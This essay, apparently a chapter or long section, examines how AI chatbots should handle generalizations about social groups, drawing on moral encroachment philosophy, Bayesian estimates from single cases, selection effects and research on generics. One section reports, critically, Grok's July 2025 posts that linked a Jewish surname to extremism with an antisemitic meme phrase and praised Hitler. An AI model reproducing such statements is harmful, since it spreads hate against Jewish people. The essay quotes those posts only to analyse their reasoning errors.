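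Basu's argument depends heavily on the assumption that Spencer wrongs the diner, which she does not try to prove. Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that beliefs alone can wrong people. Her main case happened to the historian John Hope Franklin, who was giving a dinner at his Washington club the night before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Almost all the other Black men in the building were attendants, so her guess that he was one too may have been very probable statistically.

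Bolinger's explanation concerns acceptance, which means taking something for granted and no longer considering that it might be false. By her test, a high probability alone doesn't entitle you to accept a claim if being certain of it would change the best thing to do. Suppose there was a 95% chance that Franklin was staff, and that handing him the ticket would save the woman one unit of trouble if he was. If a mistake caused 19 units of trouble, the expected gain (0.95 × 1) would equal the expected loss (0.05 × 19). If it caused more trouble than that, she should wait for someone in uniform, although if she were certain she should hand over the ticket at once.

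Bolinger argues that mistaking Franklin for staff does so much harm, even though the mistake is over in a minute, because it happens to him more than once. Hotel guests, professors and even a president have had the same experience, and people whom strangers keep taking for staff have fewer chances to show authority and to advance. Each new mistake adds to that pattern. A mistake does less harm when it will come to light in time. In one of Bolinger's variations, all the attendants wear nameplates, and a bored guest walks over to a man he takes for staff, knowing that he would notice a missing nameplate before saying anything. It is permissible for him to accept his guess. A chatbot's user rarely has such a check, because nothing she sees in the following week is likely to show her that a claim about nurses in general was false.

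Bolinger thinks the kind of evidence matters, not just whether it meets a higher threshold of probability. If one company runs 90% of a town's buses and a bus injures someone, a court should not hold that company liable on the percentage alone. But it could reasonably do so if a witness who is right 80% of the time identified the bus as the company's.

Gardiner reports that the philosopher Sarah Moss goes further and applies moral limits even to beliefs about what is probable. A consultant visits a firm where nearly all the women are administrative assistants, sees a woman in the corridor, and concludes that she is probably one too. Moss suggests that, even with the "probably", this belief can break a moral rule to keep in mind that a person may differ from others in her category.

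All these cases involve drawing a conclusion about one person from information about a group, whereas the user with a story about a nurse wants to draw a conclusion about a group from one person. Bolinger's argument applies well to the user's case, because each listener who misjudges a nurse after hearing a false claim about nurses adds to the kind of pattern she describes. Moss's argument applies less well, because someone who reports that 15% of a city's nurses were late last month has not yet judged any particular nurse.

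### The evidentialist reply

Gardiner agrees that the woman at the club behaved badly, but thinks her belief that Franklin was an attendant fails ordinary standards of evidence. Franklin was eighty, very old for an attendant, and wasn't wearing the uniform that all the attendants wore. He was also entertaining guests, so he probably wasn't acting like staff. She focused on his race and ignored better evidence. Gardiner makes a similar point about crime. Even if one group commits more robberies than another, so few people in either group commit robbery that the difference is almost no evidence about the man walking towards you.

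Spencer is a harder case, because Basu designed the example so that he makes no such mistake. Gardiner replies that Spencer does make one. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one of them has died, you may conclude that it was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow. Spencer likewise goes beyond his evidence when he believes outright that this diner will tip badly.

Even "probably" may claim too much, because a few members can pull down a group's average. Suppose that nine out of ten diners in a group tip 18% and the tenth leaves nothing. The group's average is 16.2%. If the average for the whole restaurant is 17%, the group tips less on average, yet nine out of ten of its members tip more than the restaurant's average. A model that knew only the two averages could justify a claim about averages, but not one about most members of the group.

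Gardiner also argues that moral encroachment has odd results. She imagines a teacher who believes of half his pupils that they will do better than average but refuses to believe that any pupil will do worse. He may be kind, but his beliefs don't fit together, and moral encroachment seems to imply that he is an ideal believer. It is also often unclear whether a claim flatters or insults a group. If the amount of evidence a belief needs depends on this, people who disagree about morals will need different amounts for the same belief.

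Her most relevant reply is that people need base rates to recognise injustice. A Black American is more likely to go to prison than a white one, and we have to apply that base rate to individuals to understand what is unfair about it, because it describes their chances in life. A rule that made this claim hard to assert would protect the wrong people. Some supporters of moral encroachment could agree. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* considers racial generalisations whose high stakes seem to make beliefs inferred from them easier to justify, not harder.

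Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, accepts that ignoring base rates has a downside even when morality favours it. The paper begins with a CIA handbook that teaches analysts to avoid errors in estimating probabilities. A person who rejects racial categories but lives in a society built around them cannot easily follow that advice. Gendler says such a person can either fail to take in some background information, and so know less, or take it in and then work to control the associations it triggers. Puddifoot (2019) describes the problem as a conflict between ethical goals and epistemic goals, which concern knowledge, because people who respond in an egalitarian way may make judgments that don't reflect how traits are distributed.

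*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism*, a 2017 reply to Gendler, argues that people can avoid the epistemic harms of implicit bias. On this view, people can store information without activating it, and can arrange their surroundings so that it stays inactive when it would bias them. A developer might aim for something similar, with a model that uses base rates for different ancestries when a doctor asks which patients have a raised risk of sickle-cell disease, but not when a user asks for help with a birthday message to a Nigerian colleague.

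### Where an accurate figure stops holding

Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, argues that someone can believe an accurate statistic about a group and still be badly mistaken. She separates accuracy from projectability, which is whether you may extend the statistic to unobserved cases. People who believe a statistic also tacitly assume something about the circumstances in which it holds, and that assumption can be wrong even when the statistic is accurate.

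Suppose a perfect survey finds that 40% of the nurses in a city were late for at least one home visit in March, when a bridge was closed. Someone who believes the figure but doesn't know about the closure may expect the same lateness in May, after the bridge has reopened, or in a city without a river. They may also expect it of hospital nurses, who don't travel to patients. These conclusions all start from a true statistic, and a larger survey of the same city in the same month would not have prevented them.

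As Gardiner explains Munton's view, this flaw is not limited to claims about people, since someone can make the same mistake about the heights of trees. But it does more harm with a statistic such as the difference in crime rates between Black and white Americans. A reader who attributes the difference to something in Black people's nature will expect it to persist wherever they live and however others treat them, while one who knows that poverty and exclusion raise crime rates will expect it to shrink when those conditions improve. Munton recommends finding out what explains a figure in order to judge how widely it applies.

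Gardiner observes that European waiters expect Americans to tip more than locals do, and that nobody takes this to show that Americans are better people. The Americans are following their custom at home. She suggests that differences in wealth and local custom may also lie behind the figures that Spencer read. If so, the figures could change within a few years or from one town to the next.

Moral stakes aside, one reason to ask for more evidence for claims about people is that a group's behaviour often changes with circumstances such as laws and rents. Every sample of pure copper melts at 1,085 °C, so a result from one applies to the rest, but a result from one group of people may not apply elsewhere or later. A model therefore needs evidence of how widely a figure holds as well as evidence that it is correct. If it has evidence only that the figure is correct, it can report the figure for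 that place and date but not generalize from it.

### A threshold for assertion

Moral harms can still affect what a model should say, and a simple decision rule shows how. The model can assert a claim or withhold it, and the claim is either true or false. Suppose only two of the four possible outcomes cause harm.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model asserts it | no cost | *c*₁ |
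| The model withholds it | *c*₂ | no cost |

If the probability that the claim is true is *p*, asserting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*₁, and withholding it has an expected cost of *p* × *c*₂. Asserting is the cheaper option when

(1 − *p*) × *c*₁ < *p* × *c*₂, which is the same as *p* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

When asserting a falsehood is as bad as withholding a truth, the threshold is 1/2. When it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/10. In the invented figures above, the ratio for the woman at the club was 19 to 1, which gives a threshold of 19/20, the 95% at which her gain and loss balanced.

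Suppose a model thinks it 80% likely that most home-care nurses in a city have been late this year, and also 80% likely that most of them have stolen from a patient. The evidence is equally strong, but nurses could lose their jobs over a false charge of theft. Suppose that making a false claim is twice as bad as withholding a true one when the claim is about lateness, and twenty times as bad when it is about theft. The model then needs to be about 67% confident to assert the first claim and about 95% confident to assert the second, so at 80% it may assert the claim about lateness but should withhold the one about theft.

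The rule is cruder than Bolinger's account because it considers only probability and not the kind of evidence. It also goes wrong when withholding a truth does more harm than asserting a falsehood. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the rule recommends asserting things that are probably false. An honest speaker would instead say that there is a one-in-four chance. So the rule can set the threshold for a plain assertion above 0.5, but should not set it lower.

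A model with millions of users needs the same threshold as a person talking to a friend if both losses, *c*₁ and *c*₂, grow in proportion to the number of users. For *N* users, the condition becomes *p* > *Nc*₁ / (*Nc*₁ + *Nc*₂), and the *N* cancels out. Bolinger mentions a related result, that a consistent measure of stakes may depend only on the ratio between outcomes and not on their size.

The same holds even though a model tends to repeat the same error to many users. If a million people each tell a friend a different claim that is 90% likely to be true, about 100,000 of the claims will be false. If a model tells a million users one claim that is 90% likely to be true, either all of them hear a falsehood or none do. The expected number of people who hear a falsehood is 100,000 in both cases. The model's expected harm is greater only if a million people believing the same false thing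 does more than ten times the harm of 100,000 people believing different false things.

Claims about social groups may well need more evidence than other claims, because a model can repeat the same mistake to many people. A nurse can shrug off one patient who believes a false charge about the nurse's social group, but not a town where every patient, landlord and employer has heard it. Suppose that with one user, withholding a true claim does as much harm as stating a false one. If, with a million users, the harm from withholding grows a millionfold and the harm from error grows four millionfold, the confidence a model needs before stating the claim rises from 50% to 80%. Mistakes also become harder to catch, since the friend who might have corrected a user has asked the same model.

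Other effects of a large audience lower the threshold for evidence. When a false claim reaches millions of people, someone who knows better is more likely to notice it, and the developer can then correct it for everyone. Withholding a true answer can also do more harm as more people ask. If tenants, journalists and councillors all ask a model whether the letting agents in their city turn away Black applicants, and it withholds a true answer from all of them, each has less reason to suspect that the others' cases belong to a pattern. A large audience therefore doesn't by itself justify caution. For each kind of claim, a developer has to consider whether the harm from false claims grows faster with the audience than the harm from withholding true ones.

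### Believing and saying

The threshold governs when to say something, while much of the philosophical dispute is about when to believe it. Gardiner can accept the decision rule without giving up evidentialism, because assertion is an action and everyone agrees that the consequences of an action count. Bolinger cites the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson for a rule of this kind, that a speaker should assert something only if the expected harm to a hearer who relies on it is low enough. Basu would want more than a rule about assertion, because the security guard in her example says nothing and, in her view, still wrongs Jada.

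A developer can control what a model says more easily than what, if anything, it believes. It can train a model to withhold an accusation below some level of confidence, then test whether the model does so. Lowering the model's estimate of how likely the accusation is to be true would be a worse way to get the same caution, even if the developer could do it precisely, because many different answers depend on that estimate. A hospital manager planning rotas and a union trying to show that the rotas are impossible both need the best available figure for lateness. If the developer had lowered the estimate for moral reasons, both would unknowingly get a wrong number.

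A high threshold for asserting a claim does not justify denying it. Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 80%, and the threshold for asserting it is 90%. The model should withhold the claim, but if it tells the user that the claim is false, it asserts something to which it assigns a probability of only 20%. It can instead say that the evidence supports the claim but is too weak for such a serious accusation.

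## What one case or a few cases can show about a group

Under the decision rule for assertion, a model compares the probability that a claim is true with a threshold. A user's story about one late nurse is a single observation and does not supply that probability. How far it should change the model's estimate about nurses in general depends on what the model already knows about them, how the story reached it, and above all how much nurses differ from one another in punctuality.

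A single true case can disprove a claim about every member of a group. At least one nurse has been late, so "nurses are never late" is false. If a letting agency assures a council that none of its staff turn away Black applicants, one proven refusal is enough to reject the assurance. One case also sets a minimum for the prevalence, since in a group of *N* people at least 1/*N* of them must have the trait. This minimum is useful for a ward with four nurses, where it is 25%, but much less so for a profession of 700,000, where it is about 0.00014%.

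### Where the estimate starts

Suppose for the moment that the user's nurse was a random draw from all nurses. A reasoner can begin by spreading her belief over every possible share *p* of late nurses, from 0 to 1. If the share is *p*, a nurse drawn at random has a chance of *p* of being late. After meeting one late nurse, she should therefore multiply her belief in each share by that share:

new belief in *p* ∝ old belief in *p* × *p*

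If she initially considered every share equally likely, her average estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But the estimate is still very uncertain. The probability that the true share lies below any value *x* is now *x*², so the middle 95% of her belief lies between about 16% and 99%.

In Tessler and Goodman's model, a listener who knows nothing else about nurses' lateness learns exactly as much from hearing the generic "nurses are late" as from meeting one late nurse picked at random. So if a user tells a chatbot about a late nurse, the chatbot replies with the generic, and she treats the reply as new evidence, she counts the same nurse twice and her estimate of the share of nurses who are late rises to 3/4.

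Treating every share as equally likely is a strong assumption, even though it looks neutral. After one case of a late nurse, it gives a 75% probability that more than half of nurses are late, which passes the 67% threshold in the earlier example about lateness. After one case of a nurse stealing from patients, it gives the same probability that most nurses do. The mistake is in the starting assumption, because anyone who knows any nurses already thinks it unlikely that half of them are thieves.

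Statisticians often describe a starting estimate, or prior, for the share of a group that has a trait with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), whose average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each randomly drawn person who has the trait adds 1 to *a*, and each who lacks it adds 1 to *b*. Beta(1, 1) treats every share as equally likely. Someone who expects about 1% of nurses to steal might use Beta(1, 99). Drawing one nurse who steals changes this to Beta(2, 99), whose average is 2/101, or about 2%. The estimate has doubled, but it still implies that about 98% of nurses don't steal.

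A language model has usually learned a lot about nurses before a user tells it a story about one, so it should base what it says about nurses in general almost entirely on that earlier evidence. A story about one nurse who stole does not justify saying that nurses steal if the earlier evidence didn't already support that claim.

A larger random sample depends less on the starting point. Suppose someone draws 20 nurses at random and finds that 15 were late in the past month. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing the uncertainty, contains every population share *p* that satisfies

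|15/20 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20)

The right-hand side is the distance from *p* within which about 95% of random samples of 20 should fall. The interval runs from about 53% to 89%, which just supports "most nurses were late last month". If 14 of the 20 had been late, the interval would run from about 48% to 85% and include 50%, so one nurse's answer decides whether the sample supports "most". With 150 out of 200, the interval narrows to 69% to 80%.

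The interval accounts only for chance in which nurses were sampled. If all 20 work on the ward with the broken lift, it applies only to that ward. A few stories can also provide less evidence than their number suggests if they share a cause. For example, three nurses who were late because of the same snowstorm are closer to one observation than to three.

### How the case came to light

In reality the user's nurse was not chosen at random, and this selection effect can remove nearly all the information a case would otherwise give about the group.

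Suppose a profession has a million members, and we don't know whether each member's chance of poisoning somebody in a given year is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000. The lower rate produces about 10 poisoners a year and the higher rate about 100. The probability of at least one case is 99.995% at the lower rate and even closer to 100% at the higher one. If newspapers always report such crimes, a headline about a poisoner is almost equally likely at either rate. A reader who thought the two rates equally probable beforehand should give the higher one a probability of about 50.001% after seeing the headline. If she had instead picked one member at random and found a poisoner, she should give it 91%, because that result is ten times as likely at the higher rate.

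The headline is evidence against extremely low rates. If the rate were 1 in 10 million, a profession of this size would have less than a 10% chance of producing any poisoner in a year. So the reader learns that the rate is probably higher than that, but almost nothing about how much higher.

Counting headlines helps a reader only if she also knows how many cases reporters leave out. Suppose immigrants and locals are equally numerous and commit equally many crimes, but newspapers cover half of the immigrants' crimes and a twentieth of the locals'. Readers will see ten times as many stories about crimes by immigrants as about crimes by locals. *Beware of samples!* argues that people cannot understand and correct for this kind of selection, so the bias in a sample carries over into their judgments, including low opinions of groups other than their own.

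People can do somewhat better when reminded that they are looking at a sample. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (1983), Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues asked 157 students to advise David, who was choosing between a small college and an Ivy League university. His friends at the college were happy, and his friends at the university had many complaints. But on a one-day visit to each, David disliked the college and liked the university. Given only this information, 74% of the students recommended the university.

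Other students read an extra paragraph in which David listed everything he might see on each campus and chose what to visit by dropping a pencil on the list. Only 56% of them recommended the university, and 56% mentioned how little evidence he had or his friends' greater experience, compared with 35% of the students who hadn't read the extra paragraph. Choosing at random made David's day a better sample, but the students trusted it less because the method made it obvious that the day was a sample. A model might get some of this effect by reminding the user that a district nurse makes dozens of visits a week and that she has described one of them. However, the dilemma was imaginary, and more than half of the students still sided with the one-day visit.

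### When one case is enough

John Stuart Mill asked in 1843 why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general claim, while in other cases a huge number of agreeing instances does very little to establish one. David Hume had noticed the same puzzle a century earlier, observing that eggs look as alike as anything can but nobody expects them all to taste the same. Nisbett and colleagues answer that how much an instance supports a general claim depends largely on how much we expect things of that kind to vary in the property in question.

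If one sample of a newly discovered metal conducts electricity, a chemist can conclude that the metal conducts electricity. One case is enough because samples of an element are alike in whether they conduct, a premise she may not bother to state. The user with the late nurse has no such premise, because nurses differ in punctuality.

Beta distributions show how much depends on this premise. In the example below, three people each first expect half of a group to have some trait. Each then meets one randomly chosen member who has it.

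| What the person assumes | Prior | Estimate before | Estimate after one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members are nearly all alike, one way or the other | Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 50% | 99% |
| Every share is equally likely | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% |
| Close to half of the members have the trait | Beta(50, 50) | 50% | 50.5% |

Ordinary people reason roughly this way. Nisbett and colleagues asked 46 students to imagine exploring an island where they found a rare element called floridium and a tribe called the Barratos. Students read about one, three or twenty examples of each, all sharing a property, and estimated what percentage of the whole kind had it. When they read about one piece of floridium that conducted electricity, or one Barratos man with brown skin, their most common estimate was 100%. But they were more cautious about generalizing from twenty obese Barratos men than from one piece of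 floridium that conducted electricity.

Their written reasons fit this pattern. For conductivity, 31 of the 46 wrote that samples would be alike. For obesity, only 5 expected the men to be alike, and they estimated on average that 79% of the men were obese. Another 31 gave reasons why the men would vary, and their average estimate was 53%. Estimates of obesity also clearly depended on how many men the participants had met, as they should for a trait that varies.

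The students' caution depended entirely on what they assumed about the tribe, and such assumptions can be wrong. Nisbett and colleagues describe an experiment in which Quattrone and Jones (1980) showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a film of one young man making a choice, such as whether to wait alone or with others. These students then predicted what 100 others at his university had chosen. They generalised more from the same film if they thought he attended the other university, probably because they knew how varied their own classmates were.

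Nisbett and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 students in Michigan and found a similar difference, although with this smaller sample the difference could more easily have been due to chance. They also asked half the students to begin by listing the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in question. These students generalised more from the film, especially about their own university. A list of popular subjects has very little to do with whether people like to wait alone, so a few minutes thinking about what students have in common changed the conclusion without adding relevant evidence.

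One case can be good evidence about a group when the same circumstance affects every member. If a rota allows ten minutes for a twenty-minute drive, and one nurse drives normally but arrives late, that is strong evidence that others on the rota will be late too. A letting agency's written instruction to turn away Black applicants is a single document, but it is evidence about every branch that received it. The conclusion extends only to those the circumstance affects, so the first example supports a claim about nurses on that rota but not about nurses in general. People who believe that a group shares an inner nature may assume its members are alike in many more ways without any such evidence.

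### What people conclude from one person

A model that mentions one unusual person may change how readers see the whole group, even if it warns them that the person is unusual. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett tested the effect of such a warning in 1980. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they gave participants a story about a woman on welfare and told some that she was typical of people on welfare, others that she was atypical, and the rest nothing. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* reports that a vivid story of one person abusing the system made attitudes to welfare less favourable, whether the person was described as typical or atypical.

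This result is a warning for any model that retells a shocking case and adds that it is unusual. But it concerns attitudes to welfare, not estimates of how many recipients cheat. A participant could reasonably think worse of a system that allows such abuse and still believe the abuse is rare.

In a 1996 study by Henderson-King and Nisbett, white participants watched a man who was secretly working for the experimenters, and then could interact with a different person, who was Black. According to *Crime Alert!* (Akalis, Banaji and Kosslyn, 2008), participants had less contact with the second person, and more negative attitudes towards Black people, after one Black man had behaved badly. The first experiment alone does not show that the reduced contact depended on the man's race, because participants also avoided the second person after a white man had behaved badly. In a second experiment,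 they avoided the second person only when a Black man had behaved badly. In a third, overhearing that a Black person had allegedly committed a crime was enough to increase stereotyping.

Akalis and colleagues asked participants to read a notice about a violent robbery and spend five minutes imagining the crime. The notices differed only in one word, which described the suspect as Black or white. Participants then rated which of the two races was more hostile, criminal and dangerous, on a nine-point scale whose midpoint meant no difference. The 43 who had read about a Black suspect averaged 0.58 points from the midpoint towards Black people, and the 41 who had read about a white suspect averaged 0.05. A test of how quickly participants paired faces with words such as "hostile" showed a difference in the same direction.

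The change was small, half a point on a nine-point scale, and the participants gave their ratings right after the exercise. The experiment also had no group who read about a suspect of unstated race, so it cannot show whether one notice strengthened the stereotype or the other weakened it. Still, one robbery is almost no evidence about millions of people, so any lasting change in the ratings would be a mistake.

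Generalizing from a single case requires assuming that a group's members are alike, and hearing about the case may itself encourage that assumption. In *The Impact of a Passing Reference to Race* (1999), Henderson-King had participants hear about an assault by either a Black or a white attacker. Those who heard about a Black attacker then saw Black people as more alike. If that happens to a chatbot's user, she will generalize more easily from one person to the group, although she has learned nothing about how varied the group is.

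People also seem more likely to generalize from one case when the group is rare. *One-Shot Illusory Correlations and Stereotype Formation* (2007) reports four studies in which one unusual act by a member of a rare group was enough for participants to link the act with the group. Participants spent longer on such acts and thought more about what had caused them. This puts small minorities at a disadvantage, because people are more likely to use group membership to explain an odd act by a minority member than the same act by anyone else.

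People sometimes generalise from one person to others without holding a belief about a social kind. Akalis and colleagues mention an experiment by Pawel Lewicki in which an experimenter insulted participants, who then had to hand in their materials to one of two assistants. The participants chose the assistant whose hair looked less like the experimenter's. Nobody has a theory about people with a certain haircut, so a bad experience with one person may affect how we treat others who look similar before we do any reasoning about groups.

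The evidence that people generalise more from outsiders than from their own group is mixed. In *Trust over repeated interactions*, Chang, Abascal and Baldassarri (2026) had white American adults send money to a partner who either returned some of it or kept everything. The partner was a computer program presented as white or Latino. Some participants then chose a new partner. Of those who had a fair Latino partner, 46.6% chose another Latino, compared with 36.1% of those who had an unfair one. The corresponding figures for white partners were 62.5% and 57.3%.

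Chang and colleagues conclude that people generalised only from the Latino partner. But their estimates of the two effects are almost the same size, and neither reaches the usual 5% level of significance, so the experiment gives little reason to believe that the effects differ.

*Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias* found that participants attributed one outsider's bad behaviour to other members of that person's group, but did not do the same with good behaviour. In their own group, they treated good and bad behaviour alike. If a chatbot's users share this bias, it adds to the selection effect in the stories they tell the chatbot.

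### Grok and the surname Steinberg

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, publicly generalised from one name. It was replying to posts about an account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok replied that names such as Steinberg, which it described as "often Jewish", kept appearing among extreme left-wing activists. It added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler and wrote that he would "spot the pattern".

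xAI blamed faulty instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late on 7 July brought back a set of old instructions for about 16 hours. The company ran tests to find the lines responsible and identified three. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

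The update cannot explain everything Grok wrote about Jewish people. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* quotes a post from 5 July, two days before the update, in which Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. Czopek notes that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over that same holiday weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

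Either way, the instructions explain why Grok produced the argument but don't identify its errors. The argument would have been just as bad if every instruction had worked as xAI intended, and removing the three lines would not have taught a model to recognise those errors.

Grok's first error was relying on an unreliable case. Czopek describes the account as a troll account, and whoever ran it may have invented both the name and the opinion. Grok then treated the surname as proof of being Jewish, even though it had used the word "often", which implies exceptions. Nothing in the thread suggested that Jews are alike in their politics, and without that premise one case could not show much about the group.

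The phrase "every damn time" hides a selection effect. Someone who posts it whenever an offensive remark comes from someone named Steinberg, but posts nothing when the remark comes from someone named Miller, will collect a long list of confirming cases whatever the true proportion is. The answer about Hitler is a different sort of failure, because no statistic about how many activists belong to a group could justify persecuting its members.

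The episode is itself a single case that became known because it was shocking. It shows that a widely used chatbot can argue this way, but not how often chatbots do.

### Two percentages that are easy to confuse

When users asked Grok what it had meant, it said in a reply quoted by Axios that the meme concerned how often people with Jewish surnames "pop up" in extreme activism. That is a claim that a large share of extreme activists are Jewish, but readers can easily mistake it for the claim that a large share of Jews are extreme activists. Even if the first claim were true, the second could be far from true.

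To illustrate the difference, suppose a country has a million people, 2% of whom belong to a particular group, and 1,000 activists, 100 of whom belong to that group.

| | Activists | Not activists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |
| Not in the group | 900 | 979,100 | 980,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The group supplies 10% of the activists but only 2% of the population, so it is overrepresented fivefold. Yet only 100 of its 20,000 members, or 0.5%, are activists. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, connects the two figures:

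P(activist, given member) = P(member, given activist) × P(activist) / P(member) = 0.10 × 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.005

The 10% is the share of activists who belong to the group (cue validity), and the 0.5% is the share of group members who are activists (prevalence). A reader who mistakes the first figure for the second overestimates the share of activists in the group by a factor of twenty. "Every damn time" would be wrong about the activists too, because 90% of them do not belong to the group.

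A generic makes this confusion more likely. On Cohen's relative reading, "members of this group are activists" could be true here, because a member is more than five times as likely to be an activist as a non-member, but many readers would take it to mean that activism is common in the group. A model with these figures can avoid the ambiguity by saying that the group supplies 10% of activists and that 0.5% of its members are activists. It should not suggest that membership causes the activism, since the cause might be that the group is younger than the rest of the country or lives mostly in large cities.

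Without a count, an onlooker could not work out even the 10% figure. Suppose he notices all 100 activists from the group, because he watches for their surnames, but only one in ten of the other 900. He will remember 190 activists, 53% of them from the group. He may sincerely report that most activists come from it, and the people he remembers will include none of its 19,900 members who are not activists.

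## How common a trait must be for a generic, and how common listeners take it to be

A generic such as "members of this group are activists" does not specify whether 0.5% or 50% of them are. Many psychologists and philosophers think that people accept a generic even when few members of a group have the trait, but that when people hear one, they assume nearly all members do. If so, a claim could become exaggerated as it spreads. For example, someone who knows that 30% of nurses were late might say "nurses are late", and her friend might conclude that almost every nurse is.

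### A gap between accepting and inferring

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman tested this idea in 2010 with invented animals, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. According to *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022), some participants read a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Others read a percentage, such as "30% of lorches have purple feathers", and judged whether the generic was true or false. The percentages were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

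Participants who read the generic estimated on average that about 95% of the animals had the trait. Others judged whether the generic was true given the percentage of animals with the trait, and the percentages at which they said "true" averaged about 70%. When the sentences contained "most", the two averages were almost equal, at 78% and 77%.

The researchers got the 70% by averaging all the percentages at which each participant answered "true", so it is not the lowest prevalence that people would accept. Someone who accepted the generic at 50%, 70% and 90% scored 70%, although 50% was enough. Someone who accepted it at all five levels scored 50%. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal object in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations* that this scoring can also hide a gap for "most". A participant who uses "most" in its standard sense will answer "true" at 70% and 90% and score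 80%, although anything over 50% would be enough.

Cella and colleagues investigated whether the gap also exists for groups of people. It might not, because people expect members of a human group to differ from one another more than members of an animal species do. The researchers asked 213 American adults about invented animals or peoples on a remote island. They described the island as roughly the size of Alaska so that participants wouldn't picture a few villagers on a tropical beach. The sentences were about traits such as having large tonsils or sleeping under trees.

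The gap appeared for both peoples and animals, and its size did not differ reliably between them. In a separate check without generics, participants who learned that three members of a group had a trait generalised it less widely for peoples than for animals. But after reading a generic, participants gave similar estimates for both. The generic form seems to override the expectation that people vary, which would otherwise make listeners cautious about generalising.

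In another of these experiments, 229 adults were about 17 percentage points more willing to accept a generic about people than one about animals when only 10% of the group had the trait. When 70% or more had it, they were less willing to accept the generic about people. This pattern was weaker in the earlier experiment and absent from a later one that used different sentences, so it may depend on the traits.

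The gap is smaller for temporary traits such as muddy feathers or broken legs. A listener may therefore infer less from "nurses are late" if they think it describes a snowy morning than if they think it describes nurses' habits.

### Comparing one group with another

Ryu, Yang and Park (2022) measured how prevalence and cue validity combine when people judge generics. Abassy and colleagues describe the ratings behind the analysis. For "ducks lay eggs", participants rated how likely a duck is to lay eggs, from 0 to 100 (prevalence, *P*), and how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck, from −3 to +3 (cue validity, *C*). Other participants rated how acceptable the sentence was, from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). For the 64 generics that attributed a feature to a category, this equation fitted the average ratings best:

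*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01(*P* × *C*)

Here *A* is acceptability, and a value above zero means people lean towards accepting the sentence. The last term makes cue validity matter less as prevalence rises. One extra point of cue validity adds 0.96 to acceptability when 20% of the group have the trait, but only 0.36 when 80% do.

| Cue validity | Acceptability at 20% prevalence | Acceptability at 80% prevalence | Prevalence needed for a score above zero |
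|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the trait strongly suggests the group) | 0.91 | 2.11 | none |
| 0 | −1.01 | 1.39 | about 45% |
| −2 (the trait hardly suggests the group) | −2.93 | 0.67 | about 69% |

If lateness has a cue validity of 0 for nurses, the equation implies that people would accept "nurses are late" once about 45% of nurses were late. For a trait that strongly suggests that someone belongs to the group, 20% is more than enough. The equation even gives a positive score when nobody in the group has such a trait, which is absurd. It therefore summarises how people rated ordinary examples but doesn't explain what makes a generic acceptable.

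Abassy and colleagues repeated the calculation from the published ratings and got the same coefficients. They report that prevalence and cue validity explain 55% of the variation in people's ratings, and that language models combine the two in a similar but less clear way. The equation fails on the sentence "Canadians are right-handed". People reject this sentence, and being right-handed isn't characteristic of Canadians. But about 80% of Canadians are right-handed, and at that prevalence the equation gives a positive score whatever the cue validity.

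In *Generically partisan* (2023), Novoa and colleagues asked Americans about generics about political parties, such as "Democrats favor affirmative action". Participants accepted such a generic if they thought the view was more common in that party than in the other, even when they thought well under half of the party held it. For example, 25% in one party and 5% in the other could be enough. Participants also overestimated how far apart the parties were. In another experiment, generics about unfamiliar political issues led to more polarised judgments than other statements did.

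Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, found a much smaller effect of comparison. They showed students tables of how many members of each of two invented alien groups had a trait, followed by a generic about one group, such as "Toabos sleep under trees". The 175 students in the analysis rated how justifiable the generic was as a conclusion, from −3 to +3.

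When about 75% of the group had the trait, the ratings averaged 1.40. They fell to −0.16 at 50% and −1.31 at 25%. How common the trait was in the other group affected the ratings far less. They averaged 0.11 when the trait was 20 percentage points more common in the group than in the other group, −0.03 when it was equally common in both, and −0.15 when it was 20 points less common.

One combination in this experiment was 25% in one group and 5% in the other, the same contrast as in the party example. The average ratings suggest that most students found a generic unjustified in that case. The students may have been more careful because they thought the study was about summarising scientific information briefly but truthfully. The party example may also differ because "Democrats favor affirmative action" can describe a party's official position, which doesn't depend on how many of its voters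 agree. Hermans and colleagues also point out that differences larger than 20 points might have had more effect.

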